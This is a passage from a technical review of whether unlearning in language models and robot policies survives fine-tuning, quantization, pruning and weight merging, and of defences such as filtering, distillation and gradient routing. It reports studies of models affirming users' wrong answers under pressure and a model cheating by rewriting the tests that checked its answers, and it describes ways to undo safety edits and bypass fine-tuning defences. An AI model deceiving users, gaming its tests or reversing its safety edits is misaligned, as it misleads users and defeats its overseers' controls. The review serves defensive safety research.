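| The removed demonstrations no longer influence the policy | comparison with several retrained policies | a clear difference from those policies |

A developer cannot support the last claim without a retrained reference. The third claim also needs a comparison policy, but this can be any similar policy that never learned the skill.

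For every claim, the developer should report the exact weights tested, the stopping rule, who scored the rollouts, and whether the scorers knew which policy was running. The number of edited versions tried also matters. If a developer runs 20 trials on each of ten versions, and every version has a true violation rate of 10 percent, there is a 73 percent chance that at least one will show no violations. The version chosen for release therefore needs new trials that were not used to choose it.

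## How fine-tuning and weight changes bring a removed skill back

A robot that passes every trial at delivery may regain a removed skill after its owner trains it on new tasks. In language models, researchers have restored unlearned material with a few dozen training steps, and in one case with five short texts. Pretrained robot policies quickly regain skills they have forgotten by accident. Nobody seems to have published the same test on a robot policy after deliberate unlearning, so the robot evidence is indirect.

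### What a relearning test measures

In a relearning test, an evaluator fine-tunes the unlearned model on a little data and checks how quickly the removed behaviour returns. Brief fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, which is rarely enough to teach a complicated skill from scratch but can be enough to restore one that an edit has only blocked. Fast recovery therefore suggests that the edit suppressed the skill without removing it.

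Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for such blocking inside language models. They estimated each neuron's influence on a forgotten answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. If unlearning had erased the fact, the neurons that supported the answer should have lost influence. In most of the models, the larger change was an increase in neurons' influence against the answer.

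An invented example shows why this kind of edit is fragile. Suppose a model gives an answer when its score is above zero, and the neurons that carry the fact contribute +6. Unlearning adds −8 from other neurons, so the total is −2 and the answer disappears. If later training halves the −8 to −4, the total rises to +2 and the answer returns. When the same opposing neurons block many facts, retraining on a few of those facts can bring back the others.

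Evaluators should measure recovery on forgotten material that they left out of the fine-tuning data. A model that repeats ten answers after training on them may have learned them during that training. If it also gives 90 other forgotten answers that nobody could infer from those ten, the knowledge must have survived unlearning.

Held-out tests are less conclusive for skills, because skills generalise. A policy that trains on ten blade-first handovers of one knife may offer another knife the same way, even if it had never learned to do so before. The evaluator needs a control, which is a model that never had the skill and receives the same data and the same training. The comparison gives a ratio:

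retained advantage = examples the control needs / examples the unlearned model needs

If the control needs 40 demonstrations to reach a given rate of blade-first handovers and the unlearned policy needs four, the ratio is 10, and much of the skill has probably survived. A ratio near 1 means the test found no surviving advantage. A ratio below 1 could mean that the edit made the skill harder to relearn, or that it damaged the policy's ability to learn in general.

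### What a few examples restore in language models

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier relearning attacks that recovered supposedly removed abilities with as few as ten unrelated examples. More recent experiments show more clearly what returns and why.

Huu-Tien and colleagues give an unusually clear example of a model recovering removed knowledge rather than learning it anew. Their variant of RMU removed hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity together, and accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.9 to 26.8 percent. Fine-tuning for 15 steps on five biology texts from the forget set raised it to 59.0 percent, and using five cybersecurity texts instead raised it to 58.1 percent. Since cybersecurity texts don't teach biology, most of the biology must still have been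 in the weights. The model hadn't just relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions either, because unlearning had barely lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

Some versions of the edit seemed to resist relearning better. When the edit pushed activations in a direction associated with truthful answers, instead of a random one, accuracy after training on the five biology texts was only 25.3 percent. But the model's MMLU score also fell, from 54.9 to 47.4 percent, so the fine-tuning may have damaged the model. A different attack, which cancels the average shift that unlearning made in the activations, restored accuracy to between 62.5 and 63.8 percent for every version in this group. One failed attempt at relearning is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

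Testing with invented facts makes it easier to rule out that retraining taught the model the answers anew. Yang and colleagues made a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model forget 1 percent of TOFU, which is 40 questions about fictitious authors. They then retrained it on about four of those questions and tested it on the rest. Their score measures how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduces. The original model scored 90, unlearning with RMU lowered the score to 14, and retraining raised it to 88. The four answers could not have taught the model nearly all the wording of the other 36.

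With gradient ascent, the score rose from 19 to 49, but this rise is harder to interpret. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports that a smaller Llama 3.2 model that had never trained on the forgotten authors scored about 41 on a similar measure. A model can score that high without knowing the facts because a fluent wrong answer shares many words with the right one. Much of the apparent recovery after gradient ascent could therefore be a return to fluent answers rather than to the facts, and the two are hard to tell apart without a control.

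### The effect of the learning rate

A model can also pass a relearning test because the evaluator set the learning rate too low. The learning rate controls the size of each change to the weights, and the best value differs between edited models. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model at five learning rates. They counted the training steps each version needed to exceed 60 percent accuracy on hazardous biology questions. The table gives the results for the lowest and highest rates, with the final accuracy where a version never exceeded 60 percent.

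| Model | Accuracy before retraining | Steps at the lowest rate | Steps at the highest rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, no unlearning | 48% | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | not reached in 510 (56%) | 23 |
| NPO | 28% | not reached in 510 (51%) | 46 |
| Ascent with a retain term | 23% | not reached in 510 (44%) | 50 |
| TAR | 29% | not reached in 510 (31%) | 66 |
| A different model, pretrained on filtered data | 41% | not tested | 126 |

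TAR is designed to resist further fine-tuning, but its resistance depends on the learning rate. At the lowest rate, 510 steps raised its accuracy by only 2 points. At the highest rate, which is 30 times larger, its accuracy exceeded 60 percent after an average of 66 steps. All the earlier methods failed once Rosati and colleagues varied the learning rate. Their own defence held in these tests, though they prove that an attacker who understands it can undo it by making the model larger.

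The model in the last row is the closest to a control, because its developers had filtered its pretraining data and it had seen much less hazardous biology. It began with higher accuracy than any of the unlearned models in the table but took about two to six times as many steps to exceed 60 percent. This suggests that the unlearned models had kept some knowledge that the filtered model never had. The comparison is rough because the filtered model differs from Llama 3.1 in other ways and may learn more slowly in general. The filtered model did eventually exceed 60 percent, so reaching that accuracy is not by itself evidence of suppression.

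### Relearning a behaviour

A robot's unsafe skill is often a behaviour that appears in certain situations, so it is more like the deception that Tang and Khanna (2026) tried to remove in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* than like a fact about biology. Their two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ and R1, could answer a question correctly when asked neutrally but often affirmed a user's wrong answer when told to please the user.

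One edit, counterfactual distillation, trained each model to give its own neutral answer under pressure. Another, PACT, also trained the model to acknowledge the pressure in its written reasoning before answering. Both train a specific replacement for the unwanted behaviour, much as MoRE does for a robot. A hardened version of counterfactual distillation also simulated an attacker's fine-tuning during unlearning.

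Tang and Khanna then fine-tuned the edited models on questions asked under pressure, each paired with a deceptive answer. The table gives the share of held-out questions for which an automatic check found the false claim in at least one of three answers. The table shows both results where they trained the hardened version twice.

| Model and edit | Before retraining | After 10 pairs | After 25 pairs |
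| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ, original | 71.1% | | |
| QwQ, counterfactual distillation | 1.1% | 65.2% | 85.7% |
| QwQ, PACT | 2.9% | 59.3% | not tested |
| QwQ, hardened | 3.3%, 2.9% | 4.0%, 3.7% | 85.7%, 83.2% |
| R1, original | 63.1% | | |
| R1, counterfactual distillation | 4.9% | 82.5% | 56.3% |
| R1, PACT | 6.8% | 78.6% | not tested |
| R1, hardened | 7.8%, 7.8% | 10.7%, 8.7% | 24.3%, 28.2% |

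After 25 pairs, the hardened QwQ was more deceptive than the original. The hardening lasted longer on R1, but deception reached 67.0 percent after 50 pairs. An evaluator who stopped after ten pairs would have concluded that hardening worked on both models. Tripling the attacker's learning rate also defeated the hardening, with deception at 72.9 percent on QwQ and 49.5 percent on R1.

The attacker did not need the data used for unlearning. On the models without hardening, ten deceptive pairs built from other questions had about the same effect. Based on probes of the activations, Tang and Khanna suggest that the attack worked because the edited models still registered the pressure and the edit mainly added an opposing shift in the late layers, which a few training steps could cancel.

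How the developer stores an edit can also affect how easily fine-tuning reverses it. After Tang and Khanna merged the adapter from counterfactual distillation into the main weights, fine-tuning on ten pairs raised deception only to 2 or 3 percent, but 25 pairs raised it to 88.3 percent. Evaluators should therefore test the weights in the form that people will receive, and report results across a range of fine-tuning set sizes rather than at just one.

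As a partial control, they gave the same ten pairs to the original models. QwQ then answered deceptively on 44 percent of the questions it had previously answered honestly under pressure, and R1 did so on 31 percent. The edited models switched to deception on a larger share, which supports the idea that they had kept the behaviour. But the original models were already deceptive on most questions, so the ones they had answered honestly were probably the hardest to change. A proper control would be a model that had never learned to please users in this way.

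### Whether harmless fine-tuning is enough

All these attackers fine-tuned on the forbidden material or something close to it. An ordinary robot owner is more likely to train on harmless data, and evidence is mixed on whether this restores unlearned material.

Yang and colleagues report recovery after retraining on 1,000 harmless instructions, but most of their numbers don't establish it. Their main test uses three-option questions and counts only those the unlearned model got wrong, so accuracy starts at zero and random guessing would then score 33 percent. No Llama model scored above 33 percent after harmless retraining. Among the Qwen 2.5 results, only gradient ascent clearly exceeded that level, at 64 percent. On the invented authors, harmless retraining raised the wording scores by only 2 to 7 points.

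Two other experiments are more reassuring. When Huu-Tien and colleagues fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text, the hazardous knowledge did not return. Tang and Khanna trained each model for 100 steps on its own honest answers to related questions, and deception rose by about one percentage point, to 2.2 percent on QwQ and 5.8 percent on R1. Harmless training may be less dangerous than it appeared in the early reports, though that depends on the unlearning method, and none of these tests involved a robot.

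### Rounding and other changes that need little or no training

Earlier work on language models found that quantization can undo unlearning without any training. Suppose an edit moves a weight from 0.113 to 0.116. If a 4-bit format can store only multiples of 0.02, both values become 0.12, which erases the edit to that weight. An 8-bit format covering the same range has steps about 16 times finer, so it would usually keep the two values apart. Rounding most easily erases edits that are kept small to protect other skills. VLA-Forget held up fairly well when Ranjan and Polyzou rounded its weights, but they did not combine rounding with further training.

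Someone with the weights can also bring knowledge back by deleting some of them. Huu-Tien and colleagues looked for weights that mattered a lot to forgetting but little to other text, and set them to zero. Accuracy on the hazardous biology questions rose from 26.8 to 57.2 percent, so those weights must have been blocking the knowledge.

### How quickly robots regain forgotten skills

Robot policies can forget a skill without any unlearning, just by training on other tasks. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares the large models π0 and GR00T N1.5 with small policies trained from scratch, using sequences of simulated LIBERO tasks.

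The resistance in the title depends on replay, mixing some old data into each new round of training. With a fifth of the old data, π0's average success rate on earlier tasks did not fall, while a small transformer policy's fell by about 25 percentage points. Without replay, π0's success rate fell by 70 points on one set of tasks and 56 on another. If an owner trained the robot only on new tasks, most of its old skills could therefore disappear from ordinary trials.

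Those skills were still easy to recover. In another experiment, the researchers used so little replay that π0 forgot heavily. After it had learned the next task, they took its vision-language part and retrained the model on the full data for the earlier task. They counted the steps it needed to regain its previous best success rate. The table shows this count as a share of the steps it took to learn the task the first time.

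| LIBERO task set | π0 | Small transformer policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 6.6% | 136% |
| Object | 6.7% | 180% |
| Goal | 6.2% | 33% |
| LIBERO-10 | 10.5% | 187% |

If π0 had first needed 1,000 steps to learn a skill, it would need only about 60 to 105 to recover it. The small policy usually took longer to relearn a skill than to learn it at first, although on the Goal tasks it recovered in a third of the original steps.

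The comparison with first-time learning is a partial control, since π0 had not learned the task before then. But by the time it relearned the task, π0 had also trained on another one, which might have helped it learn any LIBERO task faster. A cleaner control would be a model that had learned the other task, but not the earlier one, before receiving the same data. The experiment also used all the demonstrations for each task, so it doesn't show how few would have been enough.

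The researchers did not study deliberate unlearning. An edit that targets a skill directly might damage it more than accidental forgetting does. But unlearning methods also try to preserve everything else, and an unsafe handover shares most of its parts with safe ones, so much of the skill might survive. Either way, a fall in the success rate, even to zero, is poor evidence that a VLA has lost a skill.

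The result also gives reason to doubt that findings from small policies, including the unlearning results for ACT and Diffusion Policy, apply to large ones. A method might appear to remove a skill permanently from a policy trained from scratch, yet leave it easy to recover in a pretrained VLA.

The researchers also swapped parts between versions of π0 from before and after it learned a new task. Success on the old task fell further with the newer vision-language part than with the newer action part, so learning the new task had done less damage to the part that generates movement. If the same holds after unlearning, fine-tuning might only have to reconnect an intact movement to the part of the policy that chooses it.

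### Restoring abilities by merging weights

Combining two sets of weights may also bring back a lost ability. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, used this approach to repair a common side effect of robot training. PaliGemma, the vision-language model underlying π0.5, scored 53.8 percent on a test of questions about pictures, but π0.5 scored 8.2 percent after its training as a robot policy.

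For each layer, they subtracted PaliGemma's weights from those of π0.5. They then used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions ordered by size, to divide the difference into components. The merged layer is

θ_merged = θ_PaliGemma + Σ_k α_k · σ_k u_k v_kᵀ,

where σ_k u_k v_kᵀ is one component of the change and α_k, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to keep. If every α is 0, the layer is PaliGemma's. If every α is 1, it is π0.5's.

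The merged model scored 48.7 percent on the picture questions and succeeded at 88 to 93 percent of the LIBERO tasks, depending on the set, compared with 88 to 96 percent for π0.5. The original weights of both models stay frozen, but the method still involves training because gradient descent finds the values of α. Cruder merges without this training failed. An equal average of PaliGemma and π0-FAST scored 21.7 percent on the picture questions and completed no LIBERO tasks.

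Aissi and colleagues wanted to restore useful abilities by merging weights, but merging might also undo deliberate unlearning. Someone who has the policy from before the edit could just run it, so merging matters only when the edited policy has something the older one lacks. Suppose a company takes a public VLA, removes blade-first handovers and adds new cooking skills. A user might try to merge in enough of the public weights to recover the blade-first handovers while keeping the cooking skills.

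How well this would work depends on how the company made its changes. An unlearning adapter of rank 16, the size that VLA-Forget uses, adds at most 16 components to each weight matrix, so there would be few values of α to search. If the company then trained all the weights on cooking, the components might mix the unlearning with the cooking training, and the merge could make the policy worse at cooking. The search would also need examples of the handover, which the public policy could produce.

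A well-meaning owner could cause a similar problem by merging the original vision-language model into the policy to improve the robot's understanding of instructions. If the developer had stopped an unsafe behaviour by making the policy unable to recognise a certain object, the merge might make the object recognisable again. The merge couldn't restore a deleted movement by itself, because the original model contains no robot movements.

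### Why owners will keep training their robots

Fine-tuning is a normal part of using a robot foundation model. Mounting a camera a little higher changes every image the policy receives, and a new gripper changes what each command does. Kitchens differ, and owners want robots to do jobs that the developer never recorded. The most practical solution is often to record a few dozen demonstrations and train an adapter, so developers can't rely on the weights staying the same to keep a removed skill from returning.

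Most of this training would contain no unsafe behaviour, and the tests on language models give some hope that it would leave the edit in place. Mistakes in the data are a greater worry. An owner who records 50 handovers might carelessly offer the blade in five of them. Imitation learning would train the robot to copy those five as well, which amounts to a small, accidental relearning attack.

Five robot demonstrations also contain more data than five examples for a language model. A ten-second recording at 30 frames a second contains 300 training examples, although neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The number of pairs that restored deception in QwQ is therefore not equivalent to the same number of demonstrations.

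To keep old skills while teaching new ones, an owner may add some of the developer's original recordings to the training data, which is called replay. With only 2 percent of the old data replayed, π0 and GR00T N1.5 forgot far less than the small policies did. But if the developer removed the unsafe skill from the weights and left the unsafe recordings in the public dataset, replay could also teach the robot that skill again.

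### The missing test on an unlearned robot

The papers on VLA-Forget, MoRE and SOUL report no relearning test. Lee and colleagues call SOUL's correction persistent because it is part of the weights and needs no intervention while the robot runs. This does not mean that it would persist through further training.

A useful experiment could start with a VLA fine-tuned on both blade-first and handle-first handovers. Researchers would unlearn the blade-first handover and confirm that it no longer appeared in trials. As a control, they would train an adapter on only the handle-first recordings, starting from the same pretrained base. They would then fine-tune both policies on the same blade-first demonstrations, in sets of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and test them with other knives and starting positions.

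Researchers should train each policy at several learning rates and report that policy's fastest recovery. Two policies, six set sizes, five learning rates and three random seeds would require 180 training runs. At 50 rollouts per run, that makes 9,000 rollouts, which would take 450 hours on a real arm at three minutes each. Researchers should therefore run the sweep in a simulator and use a real arm for the most informative settings.

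Counting completed blade-first handovers would miss a policy that can no longer start the movement but can still finish it, so some rollouts should start partway through. Both policies should also learn a harmless new task. If the unlearned policy learns that task slowly too, its slow relearning of the handover may only reflect general damage to the policy.

The same two policies could then train on ordinary household data. One set might contain unrelated tasks, another safe handovers of spoons and scissors, and a third the same safe handovers plus a few careless blade-first recordings. The control is just as important here, because a policy that learns new ways to grip and pass objects might start handing them over blade-first even if it had never done so before.

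If the unlearned policy needed two demonstrations and the control needed 20, the edit would have left much of the skill in place. If both needed 20, the test would show no sign that the skill survived. Both might need only two, since a pretrained VLA can learn a new task quickly, as π0.5 did in Cowling's experiments. The developer would then have to control who can change the weights.

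## Methods for making removal last

Researchers have tried to make removal from language models survive further training by leaving hazardous text out of pretraining, copying an unlearned model's behaviour into fresh weights, training against simulated fine-tuning attacks, or confining a capability to weights that they later delete. Training against simulated attacks has been the easiest to defeat. The other approaches have done better, probably because little of the capability enters the released weights. None of these studies used a VLA, so whether their results hold for robots is untested.

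### Leaving the material out of pretraining

The most direct approach is to keep the model from ever learning the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on biology that might help someone build a weapon, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

The filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a separate language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged and go straight into the training set. A small text classifier reads the rest and discards those it rates as hazardous. The strictest version skips the classifier and discards every flagged document. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training, and the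 filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over about 10,000 steps. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best safeguards that developers add to an already trained model. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't raise their scores on hazardous biology. The same harmless training quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text.

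Rosati and colleagues brought the strictly filtered model past 60 percent accuracy on hazardous biology questions at their highest learning rate. At a third of that rate, 510 steps raised its accuracy only to 48 percent. O'Brien and colleagues used a rate between the two. They also dropped questions that a model could guess from the answer choices alone, after finding that always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent. Some of the faster recovery that Rosati and colleagues saw may therefore come from better guessing, but probably not all of it.

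O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main obstacle is getting data, since anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands. Their own attack took only 17 hours on two GPUs. But the hazardous biology text came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

Filtering may also work for only some kinds of behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxicity, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt.

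### Distilling into fresh weights

Filtering has to happen before training, but distillation starts from a finished model, the teacher, and trains a new network, the student, to reproduce its outputs.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first tested whether giving the right outputs is enough to make a model's unlearning last. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical in both languages. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

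Matching the behaviour of a retrained reference is not enough to show that removal will last, because a robot policy might match the reference's actions almost perfectly and still regain the removed skill much sooner than the reference would.

The method follows from this experiment. The developer suppresses the capability with ordinary unlearning, then trains a student with random weights to match the suppressed model on unlabelled text. The student picks up the useful behaviour that the teacher shows, but not the capability that it hides. Because a complete restart is expensive, Lee, Foote and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which only partly erases the suppressed model before repairing it by distillation:

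θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

N is a set of random weights, β sets the strength of the noise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much to erase. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20, and the noise then shifts it slightly. Setting both α and β to 1 replaces all the old weights with random ones.

In small models made to forget either Korean or multiplication and division, more erasure made the removed skills harder to relearn but required more repair. After 500 steps of fine-tuning at several learning rates, models treated with the strongest settings had resisted relearning about as well as models retrained on perfectly filtered data. These settings used 60 to 80 percent as much computation as retraining and required labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

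The evidence from a larger model is weaker. UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but the model's MMLU score was about 4.9 percent lower. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resisting relearning and preserving general performance. Lee, Foote and colleagues blame the short repair phase, which used only 0.015 percent as much text as pretraining.

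The student can also inherit damage from its teacher. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the teacher with 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction, while another unlearning method left it with 80 percent. The student of the RMU teacher was also less resistant to relearning.

### Rehearsing the attack

Tamper-resistant training simulates an attacker's fine-tuning while the developer is still editing the model. TAR is a well-known example, and Tang and Khanna adapted it to make hardened versions of their two 32-billion-parameter models.

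At each training step, they start from the current weights θ and run 16 steps of the attacker's training on deceptive answers, which produces the attacked weights θ₁₆. They then measure how badly the attacked model predicts the honest answer y* to a question x, with and without pressure to deceive:

L = −log π(y* | x, pressure; θ₁₆) − log π(y* | x, no pressure; θ₁₆)

Finally, they discard the attacked weights and use the gradient of this loss to adjust θ. Working out exactly how θ₁₆ depends on θ would take a lot of computation, so they assume that a small change in θ shifts θ₁₆ by the same amount.

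A single attack step shows what this training tries to achieve. The attacker moves the weights by −η · g, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the attacker's loss. To a first approximation, the honest loss then changes by

−η · (∇L_honest · g).

Suppose a model has two weights, the honest gradient is (1, 0), the attacker's gradient is (−1, 0) and the step size η is 0.1. The attack step raises the honest loss by 0.1. If training can find weights where the attacker's gradient is (0, −1) instead, an attack step of the same size leaves the honest loss almost unchanged.

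Each training step that rehearses an attack takes about ten times as much computation as an ordinary one. The hardened models also became worse at using harmless instructions in their prompts. The protection still failed against attacks stronger than the one rehearsed. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it required a lot of computation and was delicate. They cite earlier tests in which it made models less fluent and less capable.

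### Slowing relearning by reshaping the weights

Rosati and colleagues explain such failures by treating resistance to fine-tuning as a matter of speed. Fine-tuning has to move from the released weights to weights that produce the unwanted behaviour. The number of steps depends on the distance and on how large each step can safely be. For a bowl-shaped loss and the best methods that use only gradients, the standard guarantee of getting within ε of the minimum requires about

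k ≈ √(2L · d² / ε)

steps. Here d is the distance and L is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss can bend. A hundredfold increase in L therefore means about ten times as many steps. The best learning rate is close to 1/L, because larger steps overshoot.

A defender can do little about the distance, since a pretrained model is already close to weights that suit most new tasks. Flattening the loss doesn't help much either, because an attacker can respond with a higher learning rate. If an edit makes every gradient ten times smaller, plain gradient descent with a rate ten times higher takes exactly the same steps. This fits the results for TAR, which resisted relearning only at low learning rates.

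The remaining option is to increase the curvature, which Rosati and colleagues do with SpecDef. This method changes the weights of a few layers without changing what the model computes. It greatly increases the largest factors by which each layer stretches its input, then inserts a new layer after each one to cancel the change.

Suppose a layer has a single weight, which multiplies its input by 2. SpecDef changes this weight to 20,000 and adds a layer that multiplies by 0.0001, so the output stays the same. But if fine-tuning changes the added layer's weight by 0.00001, the overall factor changes by 0.2, or 10 percent. In the original model, the same change to the weight would have had almost no effect. A learning rate high enough to teach the model anything therefore makes it collapse, while at a safe rate most of the changes are too small for the computer's arithmetic to register.

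Rosati and colleagues multiplied the largest factors in five layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 10,000, which made the model collapse at every learning rate they tried. The same multiplier protected a 20-billion-parameter model against LoRA fine-tuning. Applying the change takes seconds and hardly affects ordinary test scores.

Anyone who knows about the change can reverse it by multiplying the paired layers together. In the example, 20,000 × 0.0001 gives back the original 2. A defender might hide the pairs better, but Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker could then split each stretched layer into several milder ones. Splitting a layer with a factor of 10,000 into four layers with a factor of 10 each adds three layers to the model and makes training practical again. The number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier. Rosati and colleagues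 show that this limit applies to a broad class of defences that work by slowing fine-tuning, so these defences are better suited to preventing accidents than to stopping a determined attacker.

SpecDef would be a poor fit for most robots because it slows all fine-tuning, including the harmless training owners need. Rosati and colleagues also found that quantizing the altered models made them numerically unstable, which would be a problem for policies that run on small onboard computers.

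### Confining a capability to weights that can be deleted

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes controlling where a network stores a capability while it learns. When a training example shows the unwanted capability, a mask sets the gradient to zero outside a chosen region, so only that region learns from the example. The developer can delete the region afterwards.

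Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the idea in a method called SGTM. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. On articles labelled as biology, they ran the whole network but updated only the reserved weights. On some of the other articles, they set the reserved weights to zero so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. They trained normally on everything else. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

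They then fine-tuned several models on an equal mix of biology and other text, and counted the steps each took to match a normally trained model's performance on biology.

| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

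SGTM was as resistant as the stricter filter and kept some of the medicine and chemistry that the filter removed. It needed about 5 or 6 percent more computation than normal training to reach the same performance on other subjects.

Compared with filtering, the main advantage of reserving weights for a subject and later deleting them is that this method tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved weights specialise in the subject, unlabelled examples of it mostly change those weights too, which Shilov and colleagues call absorption. They trained a small model on English and Spanish and left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as a normal model that had seen about one million tokens of it.

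Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, gives each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, its own removable module, so a single training run can produce models with different combinations of subjects. With half the labels missing, an 800-million-parameter model without the relevant module did about as well on a forbidden subject as a normal model 60 percent of the way through training, while a model trained on filtered data did about as well as a normal model 85 percent of the way through. The relearning test used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect more tokens to partly restore the capability even in filtered models.

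A simpler design did almost as well when no labels were missing. Roland and colleagues trained a base model without the sensitive material, then trained a separate LoRA adapter on each subject. Developers who already use adapters may find this design easier to adopt.

These methods require the developer to plan for removal before pretraining. REX, introduced by Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead moves knowledge within a finished model. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. REX copies the experts that hazardous text uses more than ordinary text does, and weakens the originals. Hazardous text then trains only the copies, while ordinary text trains only the original experts with the copies switched off. Two extra loss terms train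 the router to keep the two kinds of text apart. The developer then deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

With REX, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose only from 32.4 to 42.8 percent over 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning. With RMU alone, it rose from 44.1 to 78.3 percent. However, REX puts the copies back for this fine-tuning and deletes them again before release, so the result mainly applies to a developer who continues training its own model. An outsider would start from the released version, which has no copies to absorb the hazardous knowledge, and might recover that knowledge faster.

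### Deleting a behaviour

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) applies gradient routing to behaviour, which is closer to the problem of removing unsafe robot skills. Its method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to a frozen language model. When a monitor flags an attempt to cheat on a task, that attempt trains only the "forget" adapter, while other attempts train both. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

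In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code, and could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. The monitor recognised only one way of cheating. Penalising the answers it flagged stopped that method, but the model learned another and used it about 26 percent of the time. With GRAFT, all cheating fell almost to zero after deletion, and the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

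In a second experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model learned to imitate recorded coding sessions, which resembles the way robots learn. Half the sessions contained cheating, but only a fifth of those were labeled. After deletion, the model cheated on none of 99 new tasks, even when the prompt told it to. Under the same prompt, a model trained on perfectly filtered sessions cheated on about 30 percent of the tasks, as did the model before any training.

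This result is striking because perfect filtering is usually the target. But Ward and colleagues trained only one model per method in this experiment, and most methods did about equally well without the cheating prompt. They also found that useful skills can end up in the forget adapter and be deleted with it. Their main experiments include no relearning test, so the deleted behaviour might still return quickly.

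### What might carry over to robots

Of these papers, the one by Cloud and colleagues comes closest to robotics. According to Ward and colleagues, it includes a test on a 273,000-parameter agent that moves around a 5-by-5 grid. Applying any of these methods to a VLA therefore involves a lot of guesswork.

Robot data should be easier to filter than web text in one respect, because there is less of it to review. A web dataset can contain hundreds of millions of documents, while the pretraining set for TBD-VLA has 160,268 demonstrations. If each lasted 20 seconds, one person could watch them all in about 890 hours. Each recording is a separate episode, so a reviewer can remove one without affecting the others. Small policies also take little compute to retrain. The policies that Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues retrained in their experiments are small examples of filtering, but neither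 group tested how quickly those policies would learn the removed behaviour.

Deciding what to remove is harder. A blocklist can catch the name of a virus, but it can't separate safe knife handovers from unsafe ones when the instructions for both contain the word "knife". Removing every knife recording would also remove the examples that teach safe handling, but if developers remove only the blade-first handovers, the policy may still be able to combine safe movements into the dangerous one.

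If O'Brien and colleagues are right about what filtering is good for, it should work best for skills that need an unusual technique, such as picking a lock. A few recordings might contain the whole technique, and little else in the dataset would teach it. Handing over a knife blade-first is more like a tendency, because a robot that can hand over a spoon needs very little extra skill to do it.

Harmful training data is also much easier to obtain for robots than for language models. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to struggle to find good hazardous text, but anyone with a robot and a knife can record blade-first handovers, and a pretrained VLA may need only a dozen or so recordings to start learning the skill. Filtering might still prevent a skill from returning by accident, but it is unlikely to delay someone who wants to teach it unless the skill is hard to demonstrate.

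The arithmetic experiment gives some hope for distillation. The student kept addition and was slow to relearn multiplication, even though the two skills are closely related, much as safe and unsafe handovers are. A robot developer could try the same by training a student to match the actions of a suppressed policy. Erasing only the action expert would save computation but may not be enough, because π0 quickly recovered forgotten tasks when researchers retrained it starting from its vision-language part. Erasing the vision-language part too would mean rebuilding much of the robot's knowledge of objects and words.

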